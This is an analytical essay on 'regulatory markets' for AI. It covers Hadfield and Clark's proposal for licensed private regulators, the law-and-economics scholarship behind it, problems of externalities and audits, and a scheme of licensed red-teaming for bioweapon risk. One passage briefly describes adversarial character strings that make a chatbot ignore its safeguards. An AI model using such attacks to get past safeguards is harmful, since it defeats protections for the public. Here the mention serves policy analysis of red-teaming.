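# Regulatory markets as an answer to the government's lag in AI expertise

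## The government's lag and the argument for regulatory markets

In a regulatory market, the government licenses private regulators to oversee an industry, which in most current versions is the artificial intelligence (AI) industry. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a ceiling on accidents. The private regulators work out what companies must do to reach them, and each company the law covers must hire one of these regulators. The idea's best-known advocates are Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) set out a first version while Clark worked at OpenAI, and *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) gives the fullest account.

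Proponents offer regulatory markets as an answer to the complaint that legislatures and agencies move too slowly, and know too little, to regulate AI well by themselves. The complaint about knowledge covers several problems, and private regulators would help with some much more than others.

### The pacing problem

Legal scholars call the lag between a technology and the law that governs it the pacing problem. The European Union's AI Act is an example. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the Act became law only in 2024. Work on the technical standards meant to spell out its requirements began in May 2023, with completion projected for 2026.

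Rules can also arrive in time and then become outdated. Several laws and bills identify the most capable models by the computing power used to train them. Developers later found that a further round of training after the main one could make a model much better at reasoning. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, writes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that many of the thresholds would have missed the resulting models, although these were plainly at the frontier. Ball is the other writer who has done most to develop a scheme of this kind.

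The lag varies, though. President Biden's executive order on AI came only eleven months after ChatGPT and required developers of the largest models to report to the federal government, although the next administration rescinded it in January 2025. China moved faster still. Its rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, and by 2024 a national standards committee had set numerical thresholds for them: a model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Hadfield and Clark attribute this partly to the Communist Party's direct hold over companies, and add that nobody knows how the thresholds affect the quality or cost of the systems. Still, the pacing problem seems to come more from how Western democracies make law than from government in general.

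### What "lack of expertise" can mean

The government's lag in AI expertise most plainly means that agencies have too few technical staff. Fixed pay scales and long hiring procedures make it hard for them to recruit people whom AI companies also want. A private regulator could ease this shortage by paying more and hiring faster, but it would recruit from the same small group of people. Ball expects some of its experts to come from the frontier companies themselves, possibly with a financial stake in them. He does not count hiring among the problems unique to government, because the British and American AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, have by most accounts recruited well. He worries more about funding, and cites the US agency that enforces export controls on AI chips, which has support from both parties but still works with too small a budget and outdated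 computer systems.

Even an agency with excellent staff can lack the information it needs. Hadfield and Freedman stress in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* that much of the relevant knowledge is proprietary and held inside the companies. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser who now runs an institute that campaigns for independent audits, complains in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* that nobody forces the companies to work with outside experts. But a private regulator would need a law requiring companies to give it access, and a legislature can require the same access for a public agency. The Biden order did roughly this when it required developers to share the results of their red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) with the Department of Commerce.

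Ball replies that companies would share secrets more freely with a neutral private body than with a government that might use the information against them. This is plausible for a body that only shares information, but less so for the kind of private regulator Hadfield and Clark propose, which could fine its clients.

The clearest advantage of a private regulator is that it could change its rules faster than the government can. A statute needs a majority, an agency rule needs consultation, and a court has to wait for a case. A private regulator could revise its requirements the week after a new kind of model appears. But the government would still set the required outcomes and grant the licences by its ordinary procedures, so it would be slow to update the outcomes if they went out of date.

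The last possibility is that nobody has the expertise. Regulators of medicines can draw on centuries of statistical method, whereas controlling the behaviour of an AI system requires methods that, in Hadfield and Clark's words, "largely do not yet exist". Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* reports an example from a panel of experts convened by the nonprofit, which promotes private verification of AI. Typical evaluations test a system on a handful of prompts, while failures in real use can emerge over conversations of several hundred turns. A private regulator would start with the same gap in expertise as the agency it replaces, and it would do better only if the new market paid for research that would otherwise not happen.

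This meaning seems to matter most for frontier AI, and it is easy to overlook. We cannot infer from a ministry's inability to hire engineers whether a private firm could measure the risk of a new model.

### Command-and-control, management-based and outcome-based rules

Under command-and-control regulation, the government itself writes specific rules about behaviour, technology or process, and punishes those who break them. Under Canada's toy safety rules, for example, a doll or soft toy fails if its outer fabric, held at 45 degrees, ignites within one second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. The government fixes every number in this test but leaves the choice of fabric to the manufacturer, so the example is not a pure one. A Californian rule that Clark and Hadfield cite is closer to the textbook type because it specifies which standard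 car air-conditioning repairers' refrigerant-testing equipment must meet.

Management-based regulation requires a company to assess its own risks and write a plan for handling them. For example, the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI, such as software that screens job applicants, to run a risk-management system. Hadfield and Clark place almost all Western AI regulation so far, mandatory or voluntary, in this category.

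Under outcome-based regulation, the government sets the required result and lets companies choose how to achieve it. The result can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as requiring that accidents be reasonably rare. A regulatory market is a variant in which an independent private regulator, rather than the company, chooses the method.

Car accidents are frequent enough for a regulator to calculate a rate, but a regulator can hardly wait for a series of the worst outcomes that people fear from frontier AI to do the same. Hadfield and Clark sketch how their scheme would reduce the risk that someone uses a model to make biological weapons. A licensed firm's tests would have to justify "high confidence" that the model is not vulnerable to such misuse, rather than meet a numerical target. A government panel of experts would decide what counts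 as high confidence. Hadfield and Clark expect more specific requirements to follow with experience, but at the start the panel would have to judge the quality of the tests, which is much harder than calculating an accident rate.

### The technical deficit and the democratic deficit

Hadfield and Clark see two problems with existing AI rules. One is a technical deficit, meaning that the rules lack the technical detail developers need to know how their systems must perform. Fairness is their standard example. Many statistical measures of fairness exist, and no system can satisfy all of them.

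A law that only requires banks to "be fair" leaves open whether a bank should approve everyone who would repay or approve the same share of each group. Suppose a bank receives 100 loan applications from each of two groups, and 80 people in the first group and 50 in the second would repay. A bank that could predict repayment perfectly would approve exactly those people. It would make no errors in either group, but its approval rates would be 80% and 50%. To approve 65 people in each group, it would have to turn away 15 in the first who would have repaid and lend to 15 in the second who would default.

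Governments have mostly hoped that standard-setting organizations, which are usually private, would supply the missing detail. Hadfield and Clark think this hope is false and point to ISO/IEC 42001, the International Organization for Standardization's 2023 standard for managing AI within a business. It requires a business to adopt an AI policy and objectives such as fairness or explainability, assess impacts against those objectives, and keep records. The business decides for itself what fairness means and how to measure it, so it could comply fully without answering the bank's question.

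Private standard-setters can write detailed standards. Makers of aircraft software can satisfy the US aviation regulator by following DO-178C, a standard written by a private nonprofit and full of specific methods and tests. Hadfield and Clark blame the vagueness of the AI standard partly on the laws behind it, because governments asked for risk management and the standard-setters responded with procedures. Another explanation is that nobody yet knows which numbers the standard should set. In that case, a licensed private regulator would at first have the same problem.

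The democratic deficit is the complaint that private bodies make political choices without answering to the public. Most members of ISO's technical committees work for companies that will adopt the standards. The public must also pay to read them. Hadfield and Clark spent about $2,500 on the fourteen AI standards available in summer 2022, under a licence that forbade them to share the texts. These problems mattered little when engineers standardized screw threads or wrote rules to stop steamboat boilers from exploding, because everybody agreed on the aim. But people don't agree on what fairness requires. Elsewhere in the economy, judges, juries and public agencies decide what counts as discrimination, and an engineering committee has no standing to choose between equal approval rates and equal error rates on everyone's behalf.

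The complaint is somewhat weaker for the gravest frontier risks. People dispute how to define fairness, but they agree that an AI-assisted biological attack should not happen, just as they agree that a boiler should not explode. They may still disagree about how much risk to accept in exchange for a useful model. That is a political question, and Hadfield and Clark's sketch would leave it largely to its panel of experts.

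### The proposal and its premises

The regulatory market is meant to close both gaps by having the government choose the goals and private regulators supply the technical means. To obtain a licence, a private regulator must show that its methods achieve the government's required outcomes. AI companies must buy regulatory services from a licensed regulator of their choice, and they may switch. The regulator writes requirements for its clients, monitors them and penalizes breaches. It may develop its own tools for this, such as software that continually samples a bank's automated decisions. The government audits the results and can suspend or revoke the licence. Because every licensed regulator must achieve the required outcomes, regulators are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency rather than leniency.

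Other proponents have made participation voluntary. In Ball's version, developers opt in in exchange for protection from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing their models. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote, has turned the idea into model legislation, in which the private bodies are called independent verification organizations (IVOs). Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* also describes a voluntary scheme. Hadfield and Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, have since backed the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill to license such organizations, in Fortune (2026).

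Critics see a conflict of interest. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues most directly that developers would typically choose and pay their own certifiers, giving the certifiers a financial reason to be lenient. Clark's position at Anthropic adds to the concern because such a scheme would cover the company, as Ball discloses in a footnote.

Not every argument for private regulators is about expertise. Ball also fears that a single AI agency would become a chokepoint where lawyers, doctors and other professions could lobby for rules against a technology that competes with them. That worry would survive even if the agency had all the engineers it wanted. The argument from expertise, which is Hadfield and Clark's main one, needs five premises:

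1. **Government cannot obtain the expertise it needs to regulate AI directly.** Hadfield and Clark hold a strong form of this. Even if agencies could recruit top engineers, they say, public employment would not give those engineers the incentives or the support to invent new regulatory technology. They assert this more than they demonstrate it.
2. **Private regulators can obtain that expertise, and can move faster.** The hope is that people who now build AI systems, or test them inside the companies, will leave to found regulators of their own.
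3. **Competition makes private regulators invent better methods of oversight.** Fathom expects a "race to the top". Behind the premise lies a point about money, which Clark and Hadfield illustrated with figures they themselves called coarse: in 2017 the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in total, while Google's parent company spent $16.5 billion on research and development.
4. **Government can supervise private regulators with less expertise than it would need to regulate AI companies directly.** Hadfield and Clark picture an agency that watches five or ten regulators in place of 1,000 companies. They concede that it would still need more in-house experts than governments have now.
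5. **There are enough clients to keep several private regulators in competition.** Here too they concede a limit: where only two or three companies develop a particular type of AI, a competitive market of regulators would be hard to sustain.

The 1,000 companies in the fourth premise and the two or three in the fifth belong to different parts of the AI industry. Many firms use AI to screen job applicants or approve loans, so an agency would have much less work if it supervised private regulators instead of the firms themselves, and those regulators would have plenty of clients to compete for. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models. If there were five developers and five private regulators, supervising the regulators instead would save the agency very little work, and each regulator would have one client on average.

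## Law supplied by private firms and the scholarship behind the proposal

Hadfield argued for privately supplied law almost twenty years before she applied the idea to AI. She began with contracts between companies, where those that choose the rules also bear most of their effects. Rules on AI safety mostly protect people who have no say in which private regulator a developer hires. Much of the case for regulatory markets therefore depends on whether her argument about contracts also holds for AI safety.

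### Competition between governments

Economists usually credit Charles Tiebout's 1956 article on local public spending with the idea that governments can compete for customers. In his model, towns offer different combinations of taxes and services, and families move to the town they like best. Towns learn what people want from these moves, much as a shop does from its sales. Tiebout assumed that families can move freely and know what each town offers. He also assumed that one town's services don't affect people in other towns, which is reasonable for a library but much less so for a sewage works upstream of another town.

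American corporate law is the best-known application. A company can incorporate in any state, regardless of where it does business, and by default that state's law governs relations between its managers and its shareholders. States charge fees for incorporation, and in Delaware, the market leader, these fees supply about 30% of the state budget.

Lund and Talley (2025), in *Should Corporate Law Go Private?*, describe the long argument over how this competition affects the law. William Cary, a former chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, claimed in 1974 that it starts a race to the bottom, because managers pick the state and a state that wants fees will favour them over shareholders. Ralph Winter, later a federal judge, replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company whose law let managers exploit them, so founders who wanted to raise as much money as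 possible would choose law that protected investors.

The law professor Roberta Romano took Winter's side in her 1985 article "Law as a Product". In 1998 she proposed extending the competition to securities regulation, so that a company selling shares could choose which state's or country's rules applied to the sale. She again relied on investors to pay less for shares sold under weak rules.

### Merchants' law and Hadfield's first proposal

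Merchants have also run their own legal systems. Lisa Bernstein's 1992 study of the diamond trade showed that dealers in New York took their disputes to their own club's arbitrators and largely stayed out of the courts. A dealer who ignored a ruling risked losing his membership and his reputation, and it was hard to trade diamonds without them.

Hadfield drew on cases of privately made law in *Privatizing Commercial Law* (2001), an article in the magazine *Regulation*. Her oldest example is medieval trade, in which merchants who sent goods abroad had to trust distant agents. Their guilds wrote rules of conduct and shut out anyone who broke them. Local rulers had the power to enforce such rules but not the commercial knowledge to write them. Hadfield concluded that a state can enforce rules that somebody else designs, and regulatory markets rely on the same division of labour.

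She imagined companies choosing among rival suppliers of contract law. A firm called SimpleContracts Inc. might insist on plain language, interpret it strictly and promise a decision within two weeks of a complaint. CarefulContracts Inc. would sell fuller procedures. The state would still enforce the results and step in against monopolies.

A more modern example comes from online trade, where a programme called CPA WebTrust audited internet businesses and gave a seal to those that met its terms. Customers who knew nothing about a seller could rely on the auditor, which would lose business if its seal became worthless. In *Delivering Legality on the Internet*, Hadfield (2004) returned to e-commerce to develop principles for the private supply of commercial law.

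In her 2001 proposal, Hadfield argued that privatization was justifiable only for areas of law "in which efficiency is the only value at stake", by which she chiefly meant dealings between companies. She thought democratic legitimacy required public institutions where citizens' rights were involved. By that test, rules to protect the public from dangerous AI would have stayed with the government.

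### Hadfield and Talley's model

*On Public Versus Private Provision of Corporate Law* (Hadfield and Talley, 2006) states the argument mathematically, comparing competition among states with competition among private firms that sell corporate law for profit.

In the model, each company has a position x on a line from 0 to 1, which represents the law that would suit it best. For example, 0 might be law that gives managers a free hand, and 1 might be law that gives investors close control over them. A supplier offers law at some point s on the same line. A company that adopts this law pays the supplier's price plus a mismatch cost of

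τ(s − x)²

where τ (the Greek letter tau) measures how expensive it is to live with law that fits badly, or to contract around it. Because the distance is squared, law that is twice as far from a company's ideal costs it four times as much. Each company picks the supplier with the lowest total cost.

*Law as a Byproduct* (Kobayashi and Ribstein, 2011) presents a simpler version. Its suppliers know that the companies are spread evenly along the line, whereas Hadfield and Talley's suppliers are unsure where the companies lie. In this version, two private suppliers settle at opposite ends of the line, and each charges τ more than it costs to supply the law to one more company.

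The two suppliers stay apart because similar products would force them to compete on price. Suppose one stays at 1 while the other moves from 0 to ¼. The supplier that moves is now closer to the companies in the middle, and its market share rises from 50% to about 54%. But its margin falls from τ to about 0.81τ because the two products are more alike. Its profit drops by about 12%, so it would do better to stay at 0.

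States behave differently because the politicians who write their laws do not keep the profits. Once a state earns enough from incorporation, its legislators gain nothing by improving the law or making it distinctive. The model therefore predicts that states will copy one another.

With suppliers at both ends, neither law suits a company in the middle well. Kobayashi and Ribstein calculate a total mismatch cost of τ/12, the same as for a single law at the midpoint, even though someone has paid to draft two laws. Private suppliers at the ends therefore reduce mismatch only if the states would have settled away from the middle. The model gives no reason to expect the states to settle in the middle, and if they settled at a random point, the expected cost would be τ/6, twice the cost at the midpoint. Two laws at ¼ and ¾ would bring the cost down to τ/48.

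Hadfield and Talley accept that both kinds of competition may fail to produce the best law, and claim only that there are some reasons to prefer private supply. One reason is that if private suppliers offer different laws, they can learn what companies need from the laws companies choose, and adjust. Nobody learns much from where companies incorporate if every state offers the same law.

The prediction about states also depends on what politicians want. In a later article, Talley and Lund provisionally assume that states try to maximize revenue. On that assumption, states specialize much as private firms would. Delaware should serve companies with moderate demands, while smaller rivals such as Nevada cater to companies with more unusual ones.

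Lund and Talley argue that Delaware did not behave this way in 2025, when the state made it harder for shareholders to challenge controlling owners. A law firm representing Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg in shareholder lawsuits had drafted the bill over a weekend. Delaware companies seem to have lost value as the bill advanced, and companies kept leaving the state afterwards. Lund and Talley recommend that companies use shareholder agreements to move their disputes to a private tribunal. They see political interference with public law, rather than the states' failure to offer variety, as the strongest reason to turn to a private alternative.

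### Who would pay for better law?

Hadfield argues that law is costly and outdated because newcomers cannot supply it. The state has a monopoly on writing the rules its courts enforce, and lawyers have a monopoly on much of the work of applying them. An entrepreneur who found a cheaper way to handle contract disputes could not sell it as a replacement for the state's law, so investors have little reason to fund the search for cheaper methods.

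She also argues that public law has no good way to decide when extra complexity is worthwhile. When a case exposes a loophole, a common-law judge interprets the rule to fit its purpose, which closes the loophole but makes the rule more complicated. Some trade associations instead apply the rule as written, even if an opportunist benefits. They may then tell other members what he did, or consider whether the loophole is likely to cost traders enough to justify amending the rule.

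Hadfield's 2017 book *Rules for a Flat World* applies this thinking to legal infrastructure, her term for the rules, institutions and services through which people and firms obtain law, whoever supplies them. She argues that the legal infrastructure of industrial nation states no longer suits a global digital economy. Chapter 10 introduces the model of private regulation that Hadfield and Clark build on in their proposal for AI.

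The claim that law attracts too little investment is an inference from incentives, and nobody in this debate has measured the shortfall. Legislators plausibly innovate too little, because they take the blame for failed experiments while other states can copy the successful ones for free. But buyers may not want a wide choice of new rules. Hansmann (2006) points out that public companies can already write charters that depart from state law in almost any way, yet rarely do. He argues that charters are hard to amend as circumstances change over a company's long life, so companies accept the state's default terms and leave the updating to somebody else. If he is right, companies value a supplier who keeps the rules current more than one who tailors them. This supports the argument that private regulators would be quick, but not the argument that they would be usefully different from one another.

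Private suppliers may also struggle to get paid. Kobayashi and Ribstein note that Hadfield and Talley's model implicitly makes two generous assumptions: that courts are certain to enforce private rules, and that suppliers can charge for rules others could copy. American courts have held that private authors lose their copyright in a text once a government adopts it as law. If copying is free, suppliers cannot set their own prices and no longer have a reason to keep their rules different. Both move to the midpoint of the model's range of rules, and as the price falls towards the cost of making a copy, neither can recover what it spent on drafting.

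A regulatory market would satisfy the first assumption, because the government would make a licensed regulator's requirements binding. The second is harder to satisfy. If a private regulator spends heavily on a test for dangerous capabilities in AI models and then publishes it, a rival could adopt the test at little cost. The first regulator could keep the test secret, but that would bring back the problem of rules that the public cannot freely read. It could instead earn its money from monitoring, which is harder to copy.

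Private suppliers of law also have to compete with free public law. In an example from Kobayashi and Ribstein, the private supplier's revenue falls by more than 90% when a public statute already occupies part of the line. Hadfield conceded in 2001 that private legal systems seemed to emerge only where public law was absent, and suggested that the state might have to withdraw or steer users towards private suppliers. The later proposal for AI compels companies to buy a private regulator's services, which guarantees demand but removes a safeguard. A company that buys SimpleContracts' rules voluntarily presumably thinks they are worth the price, but one that has to buy some regulator's services may simply look for the cheapest.

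### New governance and regulatory intermediaries

Hadfield draws on commercial law to explain why she expects markets to produce better rules. Her reasons for keeping the government in charge of the goals come from a different literature, known as new governance. Since the 1980s, its scholars have looked for alternatives to detailed government rules. They have argued that the state should use industry's expertise and interest in keeping costs down to reach goals set through politics. Clark and Hadfield say that regulatory markets start from these insights.

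One forerunner of regulatory markets is John Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, in which each company writes its own rules and the government approves and enforces them. The company knows its business better than any official does, but it also has an interest in easy rules. The European "right to be forgotten" also relies heavily on companies. It lets people ask search engines to remove certain results about them, and the search engines decide whether to do so. Google estimated in 2016 that its internal panels were judging almost 600 requests a day. Hadfield and Clark want to keep the private expertise but move the decisions to an independent firm.

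Kenneth Abbott, David Levi-Faur and Duncan Snidal published a general theory of this three-sided arrangement in 2017. Regulation often involves a regulator, a target and an intermediary between them, such as an auditor or a certifier. Regulators use intermediaries to supply what they lack, including expertise, staff and sometimes credibility with the target. A private regulator in a regulatory market is an intermediary with unusually wide powers, because it also writes the detailed requirements.

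The theory helps describe the proposal but provides little support for its more ambitious claims. Intermediaries have interests of their own, and a target may win one over as it might an agency. The theory also does not imply that intermediaries improve when they compete to be chosen and paid by the target. Hadfield and Clark take that idea from the economics of privately supplied law.

### When strangers bear the harm

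Winter's reply to Cary worked because investors could pay less for shares in companies governed by bad law. Bar-Gill, Barzuza and Bebchuk (2006), in *The Market for Corporate Law*, model competition among states and find that, even then, it produces the best rules on most questions but not on those that substantially affect managers' private benefits. Competition does worst where the people choosing the law gain from a rule that harms others.

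Safety regulation normally deals with risks to people outside a transaction. A pedestrian cannot charge a carmaker for the risk of a collision, and the victims of a biological attack have no contract with the company whose AI model helped the attacker. Economists call such effects on outsiders externalities.

Suppose an AI company can choose between two private regulators. The strict one costs it $10 million a year and prevents an average of $50 million a year in harm. The lenient one costs $4 million a year and prevents none. If courts would make the company pay for only $2 million of the damage, it saves $4 million a year by choosing the lenient regulator, and everybody else loses $48 million. More competition between regulators would make this worse, because each would have to become lenient to keep its clients.

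Bone (2012), in *Decentralizing the Lawmaking Function*, raises the objection against private law in general. He sees little to worry about if everybody subject to a private rule has knowingly agreed to it and it affects nobody else, but he doubts that these conditions hold outside small, self-contained communities. Snyder, in *Private Lawmaking*, observes that private groups already make rules for much larger groups of people, and wants those rules to face the same scrutiny as public law. Henry Butler and Larry Ribstein favour more competition between legal systems, but in *Legal Process for Fostering Innovation* they acknowledge a related criticism that letting parties choose the applicable law may favour powerful sellers over their customers, and mobile capital over workers, who often cannot move.

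Hadfield's answer is that the government sets the outcomes. Bone quotes it from an essay Hadfield published in 2011, six years before her book. In the essay, Hadfield extends private supply from contracts to regulation, including product safety, and proposes that public bodies oversee the private suppliers through "performance and outcome targets". The AI proposal relies on the same answer. The lenient regulator in the example above would not achieve the required reduction in harm, so it could not obtain a licence.

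This is a good answer to the simple version of the objection, but it gives the market a narrower role than it has in corporate law, where buyers' choices determine how good the rules should be. In a regulatory market, political decisions determine how much protection people get, and competition can only affect how cheaply companies provide it.

The required outcomes protect strangers only from the harms they cover. For example, a government might license regulators of self-driving cars based on their clients' crash rates. A regulator that also made the cars keep out of the way of ambulances would cost its clients money without improving its standing with the government, so it would tend to lose business to one that did not. The government could add a required outcome for ambulances after the first complaints. A list of required outcomes would be much harder to write for general-purpose AI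 models because, as Hadfield and Clark themselves stress, developers cannot anticipate every use of their systems.

Harm can also cross borders. Tiebout's assumption that towns don't affect their neighbours fails badly for a pathogen designed with the help of an AI model. Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to work internationally, with a licence from each government where they operate. A country could then insist on its own outcomes for AI services sold to its citizens. It could not do so for a model that a foreign company released only abroad, even if the harm reached its territory.

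The benefit of learning from sales is also weaker in AI regulation. In Hadfield and Talley's model, suppliers discover what companies need by watching what those companies buy. A private AI regulator could learn this way that one bank prefers automated sampling of its decisions and another prefers visits from inspectors. But its sales would not show whether rejected loan applicants were treated fairly, because the applicants are not its customers. The government would have to collect that information separately and build it into the outcomes or the audits.

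Private rules can protect outsiders when someone represents the outsiders' interests. Clark and Hadfield describe two schemes that clothing retailers set up after a fire in 2012 and the collapse of the Rana Plaza building in 2013 had killed garment workers in Bangladesh. American companies including Gap agreed on safety standards to write into their supply contracts, and paid for factory inspections. An agreement among European companies including H&M went further by letting outside arbitrators enforce the companies' commitments and giving union representatives seats on its governing board. In a regulatory market, the government would have to represent everyone an AI system might harm, as the unions represented the workers.

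Bone also worries about the drawbacks of public oversight. If a legislature had to approve every private rule, innovation would slow to the legislature's pace. If it instead passed a general law authorizing private rules that met certain conditions, courts would repeatedly have to decide whether a rule qualified. A simple law would let through more bad rules than a detailed one but cause fewer disputes about its meaning. Bone admits that his essay is speculative and gives no data, but the dilemma seems real for AI. If an agency had to check each new requirement against the outcomes set by the government before it took effect, private regulators would lose most of the speed that makes them attractive. Checking only afterwards would leave the public, for a time, with whatever protection the private regulator had chosen.

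## How a regulatory market works, from licence to revocation

Hadfield and Clark avoid part of Bone's dilemma by having the government examine a private regulator's methods before licensing it and audit the results afterwards. Between these checks, the regulator seems free to change its requirements as the technology changes.

### Outcomes and licences

The government first chooses the outcomes. For self-driving cars, it might set a ceiling on accident rates or congestion, or adopt the principle that the public should remain confident in road safety. For banks, it might set a minimum level of access to consumer credit. Officials choose these outcomes through ordinary public procedures and at public expense. They need to know what people want and roughly what is achievable, but they don't need technical knowledge such as how a car recognizes a pedestrian.

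Numerical targets are easier to audit than principles but easier to game. A private regulator could meet a target for access to credit by having banks lend to people who cannot repay, so the government would need another target for defaults. A principle such as public confidence covers more, but officials and regulators may disagree about whether a regulator has met it.

A company or nonprofit that wants to be a private regulator then applies for a licence in each country, province or city where it plans to work. It has already paid to develop its methods, and it must show that they would achieve the required outcomes. A newcomer has no clients whose low accident rate it could cite, so the government would have to rely on tests, simulations or results from elsewhere. These are weaker evidence than an established regulator's record.

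### Contracts, requirements and fines

Once several regulators have licences, each target must sign a contract with one of them and pay its fees. The regulator gets its authority partly from this contract and partly from the government, which allows it to impose requirements and collect fines. Clark and Hadfield proposed in 2019 that regulators should also be able to revoke targets' licences to operate.

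A target knows its own systems better than anyone else, and it can compare what regulators charge and how much work their rules would cause. If it is unhappy with its regulator, it can switch to another. To keep switching easy, the government might limit each regulator's market share or require regulators to pass on a departing client's data. It would presumably also have to stop targets from switching to escape a fine, because otherwise a regulator would risk losing a client every time it imposed one.

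The regulator can write rules and send inspectors, as a public agency would, but Hadfield and Clark hope it will develop better tools. For example, a regulator of self-driving cars could require access to the cars' data and use machine learning to find driving behaviour that makes accidents too likely. It could then ask the manufacturer for a risk assessment, or even alter the car's algorithms itself. A regulator that alters the algorithms may share responsibility for later crashes, so the contract or the law would have to settle who pays.

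Regulators could also differ in how much they let their clients decide. Suppose a regulator wants banks to use differential privacy, a family of techniques that add random noise to results so that nobody can learn much about any one customer. It could prescribe a particular algorithm, or let each bank propose one and approve those that pass its tests. The first option is command-and-control regulation by a private body. The scheme doesn't rule this out, so a company may still face detailed rules even though the government asks only for outcomes.

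### Audits and the loss of a licence

The government then checks what each regulator has achieved. It might test random samples of bank transactions for money laundering, or try to hack drones that a regulator has declared secure. For self-driving cars, it would compare accident rates.

Suppose the limit is four serious crashes per million miles. One regulator's clients drive 50 million miles and have 150 serious crashes, while another's drive 10 million miles and have 50. The first regulator meets the limit with a rate of three per million, but the second misses it with a rate of five, even though its clients have fewer crashes in total. Before punishing the second regulator, the government would need to find out whether its clients drive mainly in crowded cities. Rival regulators might help with such investigations, since they gain if the government catches a competitor cheating.

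A regulator that fails an audit may have new conditions attached to its licence, or lose the licence temporarily or permanently. The threat of losing the licence is credible only if other regulators can take on its clients. If five regulators serve 200 companies each and one loses its licence, the other four need to take on 50 companies each. But if one regulator serves 800 of the 1,000 companies, revoking its licence would leave most of the industry without a licensed regulator.

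Clark and Hadfield cite credit rating agencies, the private firms that grade how likely borrowers are to repay, as a warning. US financial rules came to rely so heavily on the approved agencies' ratings that the government could not credibly threaten to withdraw its approval, even after the ratings failed badly in the 2008 financial crisis.

Clark and Hadfield see a more hopeful precedent in the regulation of lawyers in England and Wales. Under a 2007 law, a public body called the Legal Services Board approves and oversees the organizations that regulate lawyers, and it can seek to cancel their approval. Lawyers pay fees to these organizations, and the Board has power over the fees. Nine organizations had approval when Clark and Hadfield wrote. Some had split off from the professions' old self-governing bodies, and Clark and Hadfield acknowledge that this legacy constrains competition.

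### Competition on cost but not on quality

The licence fixes the required outcomes, so Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, by which they mean how well a regulator achieves the public's goals.

A regulator therefore gains little by doing better than the government requires. Suppose two regulators face the same limit of four crashes per million miles. One charges $1 million a year and its clients have 3.9 crashes per million miles, while the other charges $1.5 million and its clients have two. Both keep their licences, and a carmaker will probably choose the cheaper one unless its insurer or customers reward the lower crash rate. So the government's minimum tends to become the level of safety the public gets.

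This is not necessarily a flaw, because the scheme is meant to let the public decide how much safety to require. The better regulator's results also show the government that two crashes per million is achievable and roughly what it costs. If the government then lowered the limit to two, that regulator would win business from its rival, provided it was still operating.

Hadfield and Clark's claim that regulators do not compete on quality also depends on the audits. They warn that regulators might "skimp on performance to win the business of targets", which would mean competing by lowering quality. Their claim is best read as a prediction about markets where the government reliably detects poor performance. It is most plausible where officials can frequently measure the outcome as a number, as with car crashes.

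### Testing frontier models for bioweapon risk

Hadfield and Clark's most detailed example for frontier AI concerns a much less measurable outcome, a lower risk that someone uses a model to make a biological weapon. They propose a market in red-teaming to achieve it. Companies already pay outsiders for some of this work. In 2023, for example, Anthropic hired the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to study how its systems might speed up the making of biological weapons.

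The government would first announce when it expected to license independent red-teaming companies and the deadline for every frontier developer to have a paid contract with one. The rule would cover developers whose models anyone can download as well as those who keep their models private. The announcement is meant to attract money before the red-teaming companies have any customers. Hadfield and Clark expect nonprofit research groups to raise large donations or become start-ups. If too few companies qualified for a licence by the deadline, the government would have to postpone it, lower its standards or leave developers unable to comply.

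A government expert group would then set the licensing criteria. At first it would apply a general principle, that a company's testing must justify "high confidence" that even "state-of-the-art" attempts to misuse a model would not make terrorists or other non-state actors better able to produce toxins on an official US list of bioterror threats. The group would advise prospective applicants early on, judge the first applications, and re-examine licensed companies frequently to begin with. As it learned more, it would add requirements or specific numbers.

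This wording has an advantage over a threshold based on computing power because it covers new attacks without anyone having to amend the principle. For example, researchers have trained models to produce seemingly meaningless strings of characters that make a chatbot ignore its safeguards when added to a question. If a new attack of this kind appeared, "state-of-the-art" would include it, and a red-teaming company that ignored it would risk its licence.

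The rest of the principle, which concerns whether a model increases what non-state actors could do without it, is harder to apply. If a freely downloadable model already gives dangerous help, a second model that gives the same help adds little and might pass on a literal reading. The expert group would have to decide whether to compare each model with a world that has no such models or with the world as it is.

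The argument that a licence guarantees quality is weaker for this risk than for cars or loans, because the group would judge tests rather than count accidents. If two companies both satisfy the group, a developer has reason to prefer the one with quicker, cheaper tests, even if the other would be more likely to find a rare weakness. Accident statistics would not reveal the difference, except perhaps after a disaster.

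### Seven regulators and three countries

To show how private regulators could work across borders, Hadfield and Clark imagine seven that check whether facial recognition systems treat demographic groups alike. Three of them check whether the training data represents the population, three run statistical tests on samples from the system in use, and one asks panels of people, rather like juries, to judge test cases. In the 2026 version, the imaginary choices of Canada, Japan and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are as follows:

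| Private regulators | Method | Canada | Japan | UAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Check the training data | Licensed | Licensed | Not licensed |
| 4, 5 and 6 | Test samples from the system in use | Licensed | Licensed | Licensed |
| 7 | Human panels | Licensed | Not licensed | Licensed |

Each country keeps its own definition of fair treatment, and a regulator must apply the definition of the country where its client sells. A company that hires Regulator 1 may need to meet one demographic target for Canada and another for Japan, but Regulator 1 uses the same inspection method for both. Regulator 4 would give the company access to all three countries. Because the governments need not agree on a common standard, Hadfield and Clark think the approach could work even between the United States and China.

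The example also suggests that competition might narrow the range of methods. Hadfield and Clark imagine a company that uses Regulator 7 in Canada and the UAE, and adds Regulator 6 to enter Japan. But Regulator 6 has a licence in all three countries, so the company could drop Regulator 7. It would keep both only if Regulator 7's human panels saved it money or trouble in Canada and the UAE.

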